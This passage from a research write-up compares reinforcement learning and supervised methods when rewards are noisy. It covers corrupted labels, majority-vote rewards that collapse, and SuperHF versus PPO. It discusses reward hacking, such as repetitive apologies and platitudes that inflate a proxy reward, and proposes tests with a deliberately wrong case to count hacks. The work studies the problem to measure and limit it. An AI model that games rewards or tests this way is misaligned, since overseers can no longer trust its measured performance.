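Labels can be wrong without the model exploiting anything. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO after replacing the correct answers to a chosen share of problems with the model's own most common wrong answers. With up to 30% of the labels corrupted, most models performed about as well on the tests as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science at 70%. Llama models in the same subjects and a Qwen model on graph puzzles got worse from 50% onwards.

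This noise is harsher than random checker errors because the same wrong answer earns the reward every time the problem comes up. But the wrong answers to different problems have little in common, so a model can't learn one general trick and has to memorise them one at a time. The Llama model seems to have done this in mathematics. Its training reward rose almost equally fast at every level of corruption, so developers couldn't have told from the reward curve that most of the labels were wrong.

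Rewards based on the model's own outputs failed more often. Under majority voting, a response earns the reward if it agrees with the model's most common answer. Only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics improved with this reward. A 3-billion-parameter general Qwen model improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps, converging on a single output. Rewarding the model for its own confidence led to collapse in every setting.

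These runs all used GRPO, so they can't be used to compare loss functions. Still, the majority-vote failure would probably carry over to filtered fine-tuning on fresh rollouts. If a model always gives the same answer, that answer is always the majority, so the filter would keep every rollout. Using stored data would slow this down, since the majority answers wouldn't change as the model trained.

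Supervised training did help as preparation for learning from flawed rewards. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems, then trained it with GRPO. The model improved modestly with majority voting, but not meaningfully when 70% of the labels were wrong. With additional pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics beforehand, it improved in both settings. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning worked much less well. The benefit came from what the examples taught the model before reinforcement learning, which still used the GRPO loss.

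### Comparing methods fairly

In the SuperHF experiments, Mukobi and colleagues compared a supervised loss with PPO and looked directly for reward hacking. The most common exploits were repetitive, such as apologies accompanying a refusal or irrelevant platitudes at the end of every response, so they measured how similar a model's responses to different prompts were. With a substantial KL penalty, SuperHF's responses were hardly more alike than those of the original Llama model, but its reward was slightly lower.

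The SuperHF paper also used GPT-4, which had played no part in the training, to choose between pairs of responses from eight models. When it started from an instruction-tuned model, SuperHF ranked first and also earned more reward than PPO did from the same starting point. This is evidence that a supervised method can achieve a higher proxy reward without more hacking. But SuperHF ranked poorly when it started from the raw Llama model, so the starting point mattered at least as much as the loss. GPT-4's preferences were also circular. It preferred SuperHF to Alpaca, another fine-tuned Llama model, Alpaca to a model trained on human-preferred responses, and that model to SuperHF.

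The accuracy gains of PACS and REAL in mathematics are not evidence for or against reward hacking, because in both training and testing a response counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference answer. A model that guessed well and wrote unsound reasoning would get credit in both.

A fair comparison would match the methods on the reward they earn, since Gao and colleagues' results show that matching them on KL divergence can mislead. Suppose a filtered model and a GRPO model both pass 80% of the visible tests, but on a stricter hidden set the filtered model passes 75% and the GRPO model 60%. The supervised method would have a clear advantage, because its score drops by 5 points rather than 20. Both methods would also need equally fresh data. Otherwise the supervised model might hack less only because it had fewer chances to discover exploits and reinforce them. Problems with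 one deliberately wrong test, as in the GPT-4o-mini experiment, would make hacks easy to count, because a correct solution can't pass every test.

For reward-conditioned models, Gao and colleagues suggest requesting a range of proxy scores and measuring the gold reward the model achieves at each. If the gold reward falls as the requested score rises, the model has learned the proxy's mistakes along with the task.
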